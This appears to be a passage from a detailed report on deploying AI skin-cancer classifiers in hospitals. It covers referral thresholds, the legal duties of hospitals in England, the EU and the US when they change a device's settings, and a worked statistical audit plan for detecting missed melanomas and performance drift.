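The error rates are identical, but patients with dark skin have about twenty times as many false alarms for each cancer found. Whether that is unfair depends on how much harm a missed cancer does. If doctors tend to find melanoma later on dark skin, another missed diagnosis may harm those patients more. That would be a medical reason to openly choose a higher R, and therefore a lower risk threshold, for them. It would not justify a gap in false alarms caused by poor calibration.

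Neither approach helps much if the program can't distinguish malignant lesions from benign ones, as with DeepDerm on dark skin. Recalibration would then give nearly every lesion the same estimated risk, and the rule would refer almost everyone or almost no one. A clinician has to examine these patients, as NICE recommends for people with black or brown skin. They may wait longer than others for reassurance, but the alternative is to discharge them based on a probability that nobody has checked.

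No single hospital has enough patients to check a classifier's miss rate on dark skin, so hospitals would have to pool their results nationally. Evidence for a miss rate below 5% requires 59 cancers, and at a prevalence of 0.2%, finding them would take about 29,500 lesions on dark skin. The Salford audit by Earnshaw and colleagues had 20 lesions from Asian or African patients.

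## What the law asks of a hospital

Suppose a hospital has settled on a cost ratio of 49 and wants a referral threshold of 2%, but the maker of the classifier it buys fixed the threshold at 5%. National law determines whether the hospital may change the threshold, what it must check first, and who is responsible if the classifier fails to refer a patient with melanoma.

In England, the European Union and the United States, a hospital's legal duties when it changes a classifier's threshold depend largely on whether the maker allowed for the change. A hospital that picks a setting the maker offers is a user of the device, but one that moves the threshold beyond the maker's instructions may become a manufacturer, with many of the duties of a company that sells devices. This can happen even if the new threshold is more cautious, because moving it in either direction changes the device's performance.

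### Changing the threshold in England

The Medical Devices Regulations 2002 are law throughout Great Britain, and the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) enforces them. The MHRA's *General information on the Health Institution Exemption* explains that the regulations apply again when someone modifies a device so much that it counts as new, for example by departing from the instructions in a way that alters "the function, performance or purpose of the device". Whoever makes such a change becomes the manufacturer. But if the original manufacturer designed the device to be "configured by the user", a hospital that configures it remains a user.

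The MHRA has no fixed rule for when modifying a device counts as manufacturing one, and wants each case judged individually. Its *Illustrative examples* don't include changing a classifier's threshold. The closest example is a hospital that alters a drip stand so that it extends further than the instructions allow, which the agency treats as making a new device. The table shows how the same reasoning would apply to a classifier.

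| What the hospital does | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Selects a setting that the maker offers, with any agreement the instructions require | User |
| Keeps the setting but has a dermatologist review more of the lesions labelled benign | User |
| Overrides the cut-off in a way the instructions don't allow | Manufacturer |
| Writes its own software to turn the maker's scores into discharges | Manufacturer |

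A hospital using DERM would therefore do best to ask Skin Analytics for a different setting, since the instructions require the company's agreement to any change. If the company refuses, the hospital can still add a second read without altering the program.

A hospital that becomes a manufacturer doesn't always have to apply for full approval. Under the health institution exemption, it can make or modify a device for its own patients if it uses the device on or near its own premises and doesn't transfer it to another legal entity. The exemption's legal basis is weak because it rests on the MHRA's guidance and long-standing practice. The agency acknowledges that the 2002 regulations contain no such exemption for general devices, including software.

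The exemption's conditions would also limit what an NHS region could do. Each of the 18 trusts in the South East is a separate legal entity, so a trust that lowered DERM's threshold under the exemption couldn't pass the altered program to the other 17. A photography hub in another town might be too far from the hospital to qualify.

Under the MHRA's *Leading practice guidelines*, a hospital that relies on the exemption should first establish that no device on the market meets its patients' needs at the required level of performance. This would be hard if the maker already sells a more sensitive setting. The hospital should also work under a quality management system, keep technical documents, tell patients about the device's status and obtain their consent. It should publish a declaration giving the device's identity and intended purpose, but the declaration doesn't have to state the threshold.

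Before using the altered program, the hospital should compare it with the original, used as the maker intended, and document any change in performance. If the hospital changed the threshold, this means testing the old and new thresholds on the same lesions, as researchers did with DERM at Chelsea and Westminster.

A hospital may also use an unmodified device for something the instructions don't cover, such as lesions on a part of the body that the maker excluded. In *Off-label use of a medical device*, the MHRA warns that anyone who does this without the maker's approval does so at their own risk, and that they or their employer could be liable for damages. The agency advises a documented risk assessment and says the hospital must tell the patient.

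### The safety officer and the hazard log

A hospital that does not change the threshold still has to assess it. DCB0160 is the English clinical safety standard for organisations that deploy health IT, and a companion standard, DCB0129, applies to makers. According to NHS England's *Clinical Risk Management* (2018), DCB0160 was extended that year to cover medical devices and remains active.

Under the standard, the hospital appoints a clinical safety officer, a registered clinician trained in this kind of risk. The hospital writes a plan that includes its criteria for accepting risks. It keeps a hazard log, which records how the system could harm a patient, how severe and how likely the harm is, and what the hospital has done to reduce it. It also writes a safety case report to explain why the remaining risk is acceptable. The hospital has to repeat this work when the system changes, so an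 update like the one DERM received in 2022 should prompt a new assessment, even though the maker decided on the update.

NHS England's supporting information for DCB0129 and DCB0160 states that health and care bodies must "have regard to" the standards. A hospital therefore has to consider DCB0160 and needs a good reason to depart from it. This duty is weaker than "mandatory", the term that NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160* uses for both standards. Parliament has replaced the duty to have regard with a stronger duty to comply, which took effect in July 2025. NHS England expects future revisions of the standards to use the new duty, and a consultation on those revisions closed on 11 September 2026.

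Hazard logs also aren't well suited to choosing a threshold. Hospitals usually rate likelihood on a five-step scale described in words. A description such as "could occur, but usually won't" fits both Salford's rate of one cancer in 78 lesions marked for discharge and the maker's rate of one in 200, but the difference can decide whether a second read is worthwhile. Hospitals also rate a missed melanoma and an unneeded appointment as separate hazards in the log, so nobody has to state a cost ratio.

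### Incident reports and liability in England

Makers must report serious incidents to the MHRA. Under the MHRA's *Vigilance reporting requirements*, these can include incidents that would have caused serious harm if a health professional had not stepped in. The agency's post-market surveillance guidance applies to makers, while its *Introduction and scope* directs doctors and other users to Yellow Card, the MHRA's public reporting scheme.

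It is unclear whether one missed melanoma is a reportable incident. A classifier with a stated sensitivity of 95% is expected to miss one melanoma in 20, so the maker could argue that the program worked as described. A much higher miss rate would be stronger evidence of a fault, but no one would notice it without counting the misses.

*AI in healthcare*, by the law firm Browne Jacobson, points out that AI has no legal personality in English law, so a patient has to sue a person or an organisation. An NHS trust is liable for the negligence of its staff. To judge whether a decision was negligent, the courts ask whether a responsible body of doctors would have supported it and whether it withstands logical scrutiny. A trust that used DERM within its instructions and followed NICE's conditions would have a reasonable defence, but one that had raised the threshold on its own initiative to shorten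 a waiting list would have to justify that choice.

The patient must also prove that the delay caused harm. In *Gregg v Scott* (2005), a doctor had told a man that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay reduced his chance of a cure from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two because his chance had been below 50% before the delay.

Under this rule, the damages for a missed melanoma can depend heavily on how far it had already spread. According to the survival figures in the FDA's 2022 slides, a patient whose melanoma was still local when the hospital discharged her had a 99% chance of surviving five years. If it later spread, she could probably show that the delay mattered. A patient whose melanoma had already reached distant organs had a 32% chance, and might receive no damages even if the delay shortened her life. A loss matrix counts any lost chance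 of survival in proportion to its size, so the damages a hospital expects to pay are a poor guide to R.

The maker may also be liable under the Consumer Protection Act 1987, which makes producers liable for defective products without proof of negligence, but it is uncertain whether software supplied on its own counts as a product. Members of the National AI Commission, which the MHRA set up to advise on regulating AI in healthcare, agreed that unclear liability was a significant obstacle to adoption.

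### Reforms proposed in 2026

The Commission published its recommendations on 10 September 2026, in the MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*, a trade-press summary, describes two proposals that would affect thresholds. Contracts between makers and hospitals would set out each side's risk controls and regulatory commitments. The MHRA would also be able to authorise planned changes to a device in advance, which could let a maker offer a range of thresholds instead of one.

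The Commission also wants patients to have redress when care falls below a reasonable standard, and makers who break the rules to be fined. The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to the MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The recommendations don't change a hospital's legal duties until new rules put them into effect.

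Other changes are unfinished. The MHRA intends to put the health institution exemption into law. It took comments on draft pre-market regulations until 19 June, according to Zenopa's *MHRA Consults on New UK Medical Device Regulations* (2026). In September the government proposed amendments to its Health Bill that would prepare for a device licensing system, according to Healthcare Today's *MHRA regulatory reform amendments tabled* (2026). The Department of Health and Social Care's *Health Bill* (2026) assesses that system's likely effects.

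In October the government also announced that Great Britain would accept devices with the EU's CE safety mark indefinitely. This shelves a plan to require a separate British mark by 2030 (Law, 2026, *UK government confirms indefinite EU CE mark recognition*). The change still needs legislation and parliamentary approval (EconoTimes, 2026, *UK Plans Indefinite Recognition for Eligible CE-Marked Medical Devices*). If it passes, English hospitals will keep buying classifiers whose thresholds were assessed under EU rules.

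### The European Union

The EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 applies directly in every member state. Under Article 16, anyone takes on the manufacturer's duties if they change the intended purpose of a device already on sale or modify it "in such a way that compliance with the applicable requirements may be affected". This test is strict because a possible effect on compliance is enough. The manufacturer proved the device's accuracy at the cut-off it chose, and that evidence no longer establishes the device's accuracy after a hospital changes the cut-off.

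The EU also has an exemption for hospitals, set out in Article 5(5) of the Regulation itself. The hospital must meet the relevant safety and performance requirements, keep the device within its own legal entity and work under a quality management system. It must justify in writing why no equivalent device on the market would serve its patients well enough, publish a declaration, and review its experience with the device. The MHRA (2021) described the exemption as covering devices that hospitals modify as well as those they make, in guidance for Northern Ireland that it has since withdrawn.

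The AI Act of 2024 adds duties for deployers, the organisations that use an AI system. A skin classifier that needs outside assessment as a medical device counts as high-risk. Article 26 requires a hospital using one to:

- follow the maker's instructions;
- assign human oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
- monitor the system, and tell the maker and the authorities about serious incidents;
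- keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months.

Six months is short for this purpose, because a discharged patient with a slow-growing melanoma might not return until after that. If the hospital deletes the log at six months, it loses the score it used to discharge her. National rules on medical records may require it to keep the result for longer.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. They were due to apply from 2 August 2027, but the 2026 amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus, moved the date to 2 August 2028. In December 2025 the European Commission also proposed taking medical devices out of the part of the Act that applies these duties directly.

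The AI Act has its own version of the manufacturer rule. Under Article 25, a hospital becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the maker's original assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. If the maker had a range from 1% to 5% assessed at the start, a hospital could therefore choose any value within it without becoming the provider.

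The EU's General Data Protection Regulation, which is already binding, may also restrict autonomous discharge. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it significantly affects them. For health data, the main exceptions are explicit consent and laws that serve a substantial public interest. Discharging a patient from a cancer pathway on the basis of a program's label appears to be such a decision. A dermatologist's review would change that only if the dermatologist could really overturn the label.

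For injured patients, the main change is the new Product Liability Directive, which member states must bring into national law by 9 December 2026. It covers products placed on the market after that date and expressly includes software. A patient must prove that the product was defective and caused the injury, but not that the maker was negligent. If technical complexity makes the defect or the causal link excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume it if the patient shows that it is likely.

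A hospital could face the same strict liability. Under Article 8, anyone counts as a manufacturer if they substantially modify a product outside the original maker's control and then supply it or put it into service. A public hospital might argue that treating its own patients isn't a commercial activity, and the courts would have to decide. National law still governs a hospital's liability for negligent care. The Commission proposed a separate directive on liability for AI but withdrew it in 2025.

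### The United States

Federal device rules bind makers and anyone who remanufactures a device. The FDA's regulations define a remanufacturer as someone whose work "significantly changes the finished device's performance or safety specifications, or intended use". A hospital that lowers a classifier's threshold from 5% to 2% could fit that definition. In 2000 the FDA decided to treat hospitals that reprocess single-use devices as manufacturers, holding them to the same requirements as commercial firms.

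The position is less clear for software, because American law also protects the practice of medicine. A statute bars the FDA from interfering with a practitioner's authority to use a legally marketed device for any condition within a genuine doctor-patient relationship. The FDA's registration rules also exempt licensed practitioners who alter devices solely for use in their own practice. A doctor who refers a patient despite a "Monitor" result from DermaSensor is plainly practising medicine, but a hospital that changes the cut-off for every clinic it owns has a much weaker claim to these protections.

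Makers can lawfully offer more than one threshold through a predetermined change control plan, which federal law has let them submit with an application since December 2022. The plan describes future changes, how the maker will test them, and what could go wrong. Once the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can carry out those changes without a new application. The FDA's guidance allows for changes that differ between clinical sites, so a plan could let a maker set a threshold to suit the prevalence of skin cancer among a hospital's patients. A hospital can't write such a plan for a device it bought, but it can ask before buying whether one exists.

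A hospital can't exempt its own image classifier from device rules by calling it decision support. Congress exempted some decision-support software in 2016, but not software meant to analyse a medical image. The exemption also requires that a health professional can independently review the reasons for a recommendation, and autonomous discharge fails this condition because no professional is involved. The FDA relaxed parts of its decision-support guidance in January 2026, but guidance can't remove conditions that Congress wrote into the statute.

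Hospitals in the United States have a stronger reporting duty than those in England. If a device may have caused or contributed to a death, the hospital must tell the FDA and the maker within ten working days. It must report a serious injury to the maker, or to the FDA if it doesn't know who the maker is. User error counts as a cause, so a hospital can't leave out a case just because a doctor relied too heavily on the program.

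The anti-discrimination rule, 45 CFR 92.210, prohibits hospitals that receive federal health funding from discriminating by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through the tools they use in patient care. Since May 2025, these hospitals have also had to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use variables measuring any of these characteristics, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination.

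The duty to identify tools that use race as a variable may not cover a skin classifier that reads only an image, although its accuracy can differ greatly with skin tone. The general ban on discrimination still applies. A hospital that sets a lower cut-off for dark skin to correct poor calibration has arguably added a variable that measures colour. The rule doesn't prohibit separate cut-offs, but the hospital would need to show that they reduce unequal treatment, which requires calibration data for each group.

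In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, published guidance on the responsible use of AI with the Coalition for Health AI, an industry and academic group. It recommends governance policies, checks for bias, staff training, monitoring after deployment, and confidential reporting of safety events. The guidance is voluntary, so a hospital doesn't lose its accreditation for ignoring it, but a patient's lawyer could still use it as evidence of what a careful hospital does.

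State law decides most claims over a missed melanoma. Doctors are liable for their own negligence, and hospitals are usually liable for their employees' negligence and sometimes for choosing or supervising a device badly. Claims against the device's maker depend partly on how the FDA reviewed it. In *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008), the Supreme Court barred most state-law claims against makers of devices that had gone through the FDA's full approval process, as MelaFind had. A patient whose melanoma is missed after assessment with such a device may be able to sue only the doctor and the hospital.

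American courts have occasionally imposed their own threshold. In *Helling v. Carey* (1974), the Supreme Court of Washington State found two eye doctors negligent for not giving a woman under 40 a simple glaucoma test. About one in 25,000 people under 40 had the disease, and eye doctors did not routinely test them for it. If the test was worth doing at that probability, untreated glaucoma must be at least 25,000 times as bad as an unneeded test. Few courts have followed the decision, but it shows that keeping to a profession's usual threshold is not a complete defence.

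### Does anyone have to write down the cost ratio?

None of these laws or standards requires it. Several require a judgement about whether benefits outweigh risks, and the table gives the closest provision in each.

| Rule | Closest provision | Who has to act on it | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DCB0160, England | Criteria for accepting clinical risks | Hospital | Must have regard to it |
| Medical Devices Regulations 2002, Great Britain | "acceptable risks when weighed against the benefits to the patient" | Maker | Yes |
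| Medical Device Regulation, EU | Parameters for judging "the acceptability of the benefit-risk ratio" | Maker | Yes |
| AI Act, EU | A record of "what the system is designed to optimise for" | Maker | From August 2028 for devices |
| Federal device law, US | "weighing any probable benefit to health" against probable risks | FDA | Yes |
| 45 CFR 92.210, US | "reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination" | Hospital | Yes |
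| Joint Commission guidance, US | Monitoring and bias checks | Hospital | No |

The wording of the EU's Medical Device Regulation comes closest to requiring a cost ratio, but its "benefit-risk ratio" compares all of a device's benefits with all of its risks. A maker can satisfy it with a sensitivity target and never state a cost ratio. Annex IV of the AI Act also requires makers to record decisions about technical trade-offs, but "at least 95% sensitivity for melanoma" would probably be enough there too. The maker keeps both documents for regulators, so a hospital may never see them.

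Hospital lawyers may advise against writing the ratio down voluntarily, since a document that equates one missed melanoma with 49 unneeded referrals would look callous to a jury. Experiments published in 2000 by the economist W. Kip Viscusi give this worry some support. Mock jurors tended to punish a company more heavily if the company had weighed the cost of a safety measure against the lives it would save. English judges decide negligence claims without a jury and ask whether a decision was logical, so a reasoned ratio is more likely to help a hospital there.

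An expert witness can calculate the ratio from the threshold or from the hospital's results, so leaving it out doesn't remove the risk. An English hospital could include the ratio in the criteria for accepting risks in its DCB0160 plan and name the person who approved it. It could also require the maker, by contract, to disclose the ratio each setting implies at the hospital's own prevalence, and to give notice before an update changes it.

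## An audit plan for a hospital, worked through with numbers

Many American hospitals don't routinely check their AI on their own patients. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that 70.7% of hospitals that used machine learning checked the accuracy of all or most of their models in 2024, up from 62.6% the year before. The share that checked for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%, and 58.1% monitored their models after deployment. Most of the hospitals that monitored their models had no continuous way to detect a decline, according to *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment*. These figures cover models of every kind, so they don't show how many hospitals would notice that a skin classifier was missing melanomas. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*,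 found that 55% of hospitals used AI to help interpret medical images in 2025.

The plan below is for an invented English hospital whose classifier assesses 200 lesions a month. Fourteen of them (7%) are cancers, including four melanomas, and the classifier marks 60 of the 200 lesions for discharge. Steps with no named source are inferences from the cases in earlier sections.

### Before the classifier goes live

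The hospital first writes down its loss matrix and the reasons for each entry, and the medical director signs the record. No published recommendation includes this step, but without the record nobody can judge later whether the results are good enough. Suppose the hospital decides, after consulting patients, that a missed cancer is as bad as 90 unneeded appointments.

That figure also determines when the hospital can stop paying for a second read. At Salford, 311 second reads cost the equivalent of about 138 unneeded appointments, or 0.44 each. A second read is therefore worthwhile if

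share of discharges in which it finds a cancer × R > 0.44.

With R = 90, the break-even share is about 0.5%. This hospital should drop the second read if second readers find cancer in fewer than one discharge in 200, and keep it otherwise. The answer depends heavily on which cancers the program misses. If they are mostly basal cell carcinomas and the hospital counts the average miss as equal to 20 appointments, the break-even share rises to 2.2%.

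The next step is a silent trial, in which the program assesses real patients but nobody treating them sees its answers. As in the DermDx study, the answers therefore can't affect who gets a biopsy. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes a silent trial at an NHS trust, which used the results to choose the program's settings and prepare its DCB0160 safety case.

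Three months of silent running would include only 42 cancers. The hospital could add stored images from the previous nine months, if staff took them with the same equipment, to make 2,400 lesions with 168 cancers. Suppose the maker offers two settings, with these invented results:

| | Cancers flagged (of 168) | Harmless lesions flagged (of 2,232) | Lesions marked for discharge |
|---|---|---|---|
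| Cautious setting | 163 | 1,517 | 720 |
| Relaxed setting | 158 | 1,162 | 1,080 |

The hospital then calculates net benefit over a range of cost ratios, in case it later revises its chosen ratio. The table shows net benefit as cancers found minus weighted false alarms, per 1,000 lesions.

| Cost ratio | Refer everyone | Cautious setting | Relaxed setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 51.4 | 55.3 | 56.2 |
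| 90 | 59.7 | 60.9 | 60.5 |
| 150 | 63.8 | 63.7 | 62.6 |

At a ratio of 90, the cautious setting is best by a small margin. The relaxed setting misses five more cancers and spares 355 more harmless lesions, or 71 for each additional cancer missed. With such small numbers, the five could easily have been two or twelve, which would change the 71 to 178 or 30. A year of one hospital's data is enough to rule out a bad setting, but not to choose reliably between two reasonable ones.

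The silent trial also supplies the data for recalibration, if the maker discloses the scores. Suppose the scores of all 2,400 lesions add up to 336 expected cancers, twice the 168 that doctors found. Roughly halving the odds of every score corrects the average, and 168 cancers are enough to estimate that correction to within about 15%. They are much less informative about the low scores, because only five of the 720 lesions that the cautious setting marked for discharge were cancers. The true risk in that group could be less than half or more than twice the observed 0.7%. The observed risk is already above the hospital's limit of 0.5%, so the classifier should go live with a second read.

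### How many clean results are enough

Suppose the hospital checks n discharged patients and finds no cancers. If the true rate were 0.5%, the chance of finding none would be 0.995ⁿ. This falls below 5% at n = 598, so finding no cancers in 598 patients shows with 95% confidence that the rate is under 0.5%. At 60 discharges a month, reaching 598 patients takes ten months.

A program exactly as good as DERM's maker says DERM is, with one cancer in every 200 lesions it labels benign, would pass this test only one time in 20. The hospital could plan a longer test that allows a few cancers, such as 947 cases with at most one cancer or 1,258 with at most two.

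| True share of discharges that are cancers | Chance of none in 598 | Chance of two or fewer in 1,258 |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3% (Salford's rate) | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 5% |
| 0.2% | 30% | 54% |
| 0.1% | 55% | 87% |

The longer test is fairer to a good program but takes 21 months. The hospital has to choose which test to use in advance. If it starts with 598 cases, extends to 947 after finding a cancer, and extends again to 1,258 after finding another, a program with a true rate of 0.5% has about a 9% chance of passing at some point, nearly double the intended 5%.

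Second readers work from the same photographs as the program, so they can miss the same cancers. If they find no cancer in 598 discharges, the hospital can conclude only that fewer than 0.5% of discharges are cancers a second reader would recognise. If second readers catch half of the cancers the program misses, the true rate of missed cancers among discharges could be as high as 1%.

Sensitivity needs a separate calculation. As with the conformal method, detecting all of 59 cancers shows that sensitivity is above 95%. But a program with a true sensitivity of 97% would detect all 59 only about one time in six. Allowing one miss raises the requirement to 93 cancers, and allowing two raises it to 124. *Performance of an Artificial Intelligence Program*, a study of gastric cancer, used a similar calculation. With an expected sensitivity of 85%, the study needed 68 early cancers for the lower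 confidence limit to exceed 75%. The researchers doubled that number to include a wider variety of tumours.

### Pooling hospitals

West Suffolk's results show how little one small hospital can prove. After the 2022 update, DERM labelled all 18 of its melanomas correctly, but Thomas and colleagues give a 95% confidence interval that starts at 82.4%. In Birmingham, 58 out of 58 gave a lower limit of 93.8%. Neither hospital could show on its own that the program met its 95% target. Together they had 76 out of 76, and the same method gives a lower limit of 95.2%. (This method uses a two-sided interval, which needs 73 cancers with no misses, not 59. It also covers only the melanomas that somebody found.)

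A report of pooled figures should still list each hospital separately, because a good average can hide an outlier, such as Birmingham in the national data on missed melanomas.

The audit needs by far the most lesions for patients with darker skin, because finding 59 cancers at a prevalence of 0.2% would take about 29,500 lesions. If these patients made up 2% to 4% of the roughly 500,000 urgent referrals a year, the share the maker reports, a national audit would take one and a half to three years. The invented hospital, which sees four to eight such lesions a month, would need at least 300 years.

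Hospitals could test sensitivity more quickly, because that requires only cancers. They could collect stored dermoscopic images of every biopsy-proven cancer on dark skin from the past decade and run the program on them. The set would over-represent cancers that doctors found easy to recognise, so the program could do well on it and still miss harder cases, but poor results would be a clear warning.

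Pooling also depends on hospitals recording skin type. In Birmingham, where this was optional, staff left it blank for 63% of the lesions in the first period and 35% in the second. An audit should also count excluded lesions by skin type, because DERM can't assess palms, soles or nails, where people with darker skin are most likely to develop melanoma. Otherwise, a hospital could report excellent accuracy on dark skin even though the program never assessed the most dangerous lesions.

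### Checking discharges

Thomas and colleagues recommend starting with a second read and reviewing performance before removing that read. As an example of a sufficient result, they give sensitivity for skin cancer at or above the stated target for at least six months at two or more hospitals. Two hospitals the size of the invented one would together see 48 melanomas in six months. A program with a true sensitivity of 90% for melanoma would have about a one-in-eight chance of missing no more than two of them and so appearing to meet a 95% target. The rule would be stronger if it required the lower confidence limit for sensitivity to reach the target.

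The hospital loses its main source of information about missed cancers when the second read ends. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* describes the same problem in radiology, where hospitals usually find errors by comparing one reader's report with another's. It suggests having radiologists report a random sample of the X-rays that the program classified as normal. It also warns against relying on incident reports, because staff seldom file them for medical devices.

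A single hospital can learn little from a random sample. If the invented hospital rechecked 10% of its discharges, it would check 72 patients a year and need more than eight years to reach 598. Even at Salford's rate, the hospital would have a 40% chance of finding no cancers in a year. But a region that discharged 30,000 patients a year could reach 600 in one year by checking one in 50. Ideally a dermatologist would examine these patients in person.

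The hospital can find more cancers with the same number of checks by concentrating on the discharged lesions with the highest scores. Suppose that five of a year's 720 discharges are cancers, and four of those are among the 144 lesions with the highest scores. Checking all 144, plus a random tenth of the rest, takes about 200 checks and should find four of the five. The same number of checks spread at random would find one or two. To estimate the overall rate of cancer among discharges, the analyst has to count each cancer found in the random tenth ten times.

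Some missed cancers will appear only when patients come back. Thomas and colleagues recommend an active search for patients who return with the same lesion, and ask whether they will always return through the same pathway. They count a returning cancer against the service only if the patient comes back within six months, which is too short. Four lesions from Birmingham's earlier patients proved to be cancer on a second visit, and only one of these visits came within six months of the first. (DERM had not marked any of the four for discharge.)

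The hospital should therefore match its list of discharged patients against its pathology laboratory's reports every month, and against the national cancer registry every year for at least three years. It can use the laboratory reports to find patients who return through another clinic, and the registry to also find those who go to another hospital. Thomas and colleagues advise agreeing on access to pathology reports before launch, because different organisations may own the data.

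Each missed cancer then needs a root-cause review. In the process that Thomas and colleagues describe, three dermatologists and an AI expert study the images and the pathology report. They decide whether the lesion should have been excluded, whether it looked unusual, or whether the miss came from a technical fault or a weakness in the program. If the patient had returned, they also judge whether the cancer was already there at the first visit.

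The "should have been excluded" category needs careful checking because it could be used to blame the photographer for any awkward miss. DERM's first version labelled two deposits of melanoma beneath normal-looking skin as benign, and the panel decided that these lesions had been unsuitable for the service. That seems reasonable, since photographs of the surface couldn't show the melanoma. An audit should still report such cases as misses by the service, even when it doesn't count them against the program.

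### Charts, drift and late results

A classifier that passes every test at launch can get worse later because the patients, cameras or referral habits change, which is called drift. A control chart helps distinguish drift from chance variation. The hospital plots a figure each month and draws limits three standard errors above and below its usual value, so points rarely fall outside the limits by chance alone.

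For the share of lesions marked for discharge, usually 30% of 200, the standard error is

√(0.30 × 0.70 / 200) = 3.2 percentage points,

so the limits are about 20% and 40%. This chart needs no biopsy results, and a point outside the limits should send someone to check the cameras within days. Equipment does go wrong. A routine audit by DERM's maker found that staff had taken some pictures with a type of dermoscope it had not approved.

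The same chart for cancers is much less sensitive. Cancers usually make up 7% of the lesions, and the monthly limits are 1.6% and 12.4%. Even if the cancer rate halved, the next point would probably fall inside those limits. Plotting quarterly figures narrows the limits to 3.9% and 10.1%.

Late biopsy results can also create false drift, as Thomas and colleagues acknowledged in their reply to critics. If half of last month's 14 cancers are still waiting for a result, the chart shows a cancer rate of 3.5% even though the true rate hasn't changed. To avoid this, the hospital can group patients by the month of their first photograph, state how many results are missing, and wait until nearly all have arrived before judging that month.

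To detect calibration drift, the analyst compares the number of cancers the scores predict with the number doctors find. If a quarter's scores add up to 42 and doctors find 60 cancers, the program has probably started to understate the risk, since chance alone would produce a count that high less than 1% of the time. The program's ability to rank patients by risk can also drift. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment* cites a COVID-19 program whose AUC averaged about 0.70 over 19 weeks but ranged from 0.66 to 0.74 in different parts of that period.

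Some methods estimate a program's performance before any results arrive. Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, present a tool called MOVAL and give skin-lesion classification as one of its uses. The basic idea is that if a program's confidence is well calibrated, its average confidence equals its accuracy:

estimated accuracy = (1 / M) × Σ q_i,

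where q_i is the calibrated confidence in the answer for lesion i and M is the number of lesions.

Accuracy is a poor measure of how well the program detects melanoma, but a similar sum can estimate sensitivity. Suppose the melanoma probabilities of a month's 200 lesions add up to 4.0, and the lesions the program flagged account for 3.8 of that. The estimated sensitivity is 3.8/4.0, or 95%. If the estimate fell to 80% the week after a change of phone, the hospital would have a warning months before the pathology reports could show a problem.

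MOVAL adds a separate correction for each diagnosis. Networks trained on unbalanced archives tend to be overconfident about common diagnoses and underconfident about rare ones, and a single temperature can't correct both. In tests that included ordinary photographs and medical images, Li and colleagues report that MOVAL's estimation error on real-world classification tasks was 43% lower than that of the best earlier methods.

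These estimates can't replace checking patients. MOVAL learns its corrections from labelled images like those the program was developed on, and in the smartphone experiment by Shakir and colleagues, a correction learned that way left large errors on new photographs. The estimates also barely reflect confident mistakes. A melanoma that the program scores at 0.1% adds only 0.001 to the expected total, so missing it hardly changes the estimate. A sudden fall in estimated sensitivity is a good reason to investigate, but a steady estimate of 95% doesn't justify dropping the second read.

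### Deciding in advance when to stop

*Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare Administration and Clinical Informatics* recommends defining the indicators beforehand and lists the possible responses to a decline: reviewing, recalibrating, retraining, restricting or withdrawing the program. What should trigger each response is an open research question according to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, as is how to audit calibration when results are late or few. The triggers below are therefore inferences from the invented hospital's numbers.

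| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| A melanoma in a discharged patient | Root-cause review within two weeks |
| Five or more cancers among six months' discharges (360) | Restore the second read, or keep it if it is still in place |
| Share marked for discharge outside 20% to 40% | Check cameras and referrals, with a second read until someone finds the cause |
| More than 10% of results missing after six months | No relaxation of checks |
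| Software update | Restore the second read and repeat the silent comparison |

A single missed melanoma wouldn't stop the program. In the national data, DERM would have discharged one melanoma in 21, which for this hospital is about two a year. A rule that stopped the program at the first miss would end it within months, even if it was working as expected. A hospital that finds two missed melanomas a year unacceptable shouldn't start autonomous discharge.

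The five-cancer rule has a different weakness, which is that it can easily miss a real increase. If the true rate is 0.5%, the hospital has only a 4% chance of a false alarm in any six months, but if the rate rises to Salford's 1.3%, the rule detects the change only about half the time. Six such hospitals pooling their results would have 2,160 discharges in six months. With a trigger of 18 cancers, they would have a 3% chance of a false alarm and a 98% chance of detecting the higher rate. These calculations assume that someone checks every discharge, so they apply fully only while the second read is in place.

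Before accepting a software update, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same stored images. Suppose that among last year's 168 cancers, the new version misses four that the old one caught and catches one that the old one missed, but it also spares 200 more harmless lesions. Overall, it misses three more cancers and spares about 67 lesions for each. That is below the cost ratio of 90, so the hospital should refuse the update or ask for a more cautious setting. If it accepts an update, the count towards 598 starts again, because clean results from the old version don't show how well the new one performs.

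### Utah's acne prescriptions

In October 2026 Utah began a pilot with gates of this kind. *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the state allowed Nolla Health's program to write initial prescriptions for acne under physician oversight. ABC News' *Utah medical company announces 'AI-powered prescriptions'* (2026) gives the company's account of the stages.

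| Stage | Patients | Physicians' role | Minimum length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | First 100 | Two approve every prescription before the patient gets it | 4 weeks |
| 2 | Up to 500 | One reviews every case afterwards, at least weekly | 8 weeks |
| 3 | Later patients | One reviews a 10% sample each month, and every side effect or escalation | None given |

To move up a stage, the program needs 95% agreement with physicians, no serious adverse events and written approval from the state. Small samples leave these rates uncertain. If physicians agree with 95 of the first 100 prescriptions, the true rate of agreement could be anywhere from 89% to 98%. If none of 100 patients has a serious adverse event, the true rate could still be as high as 3%. With none among 500, it could be as high as 0.6%.

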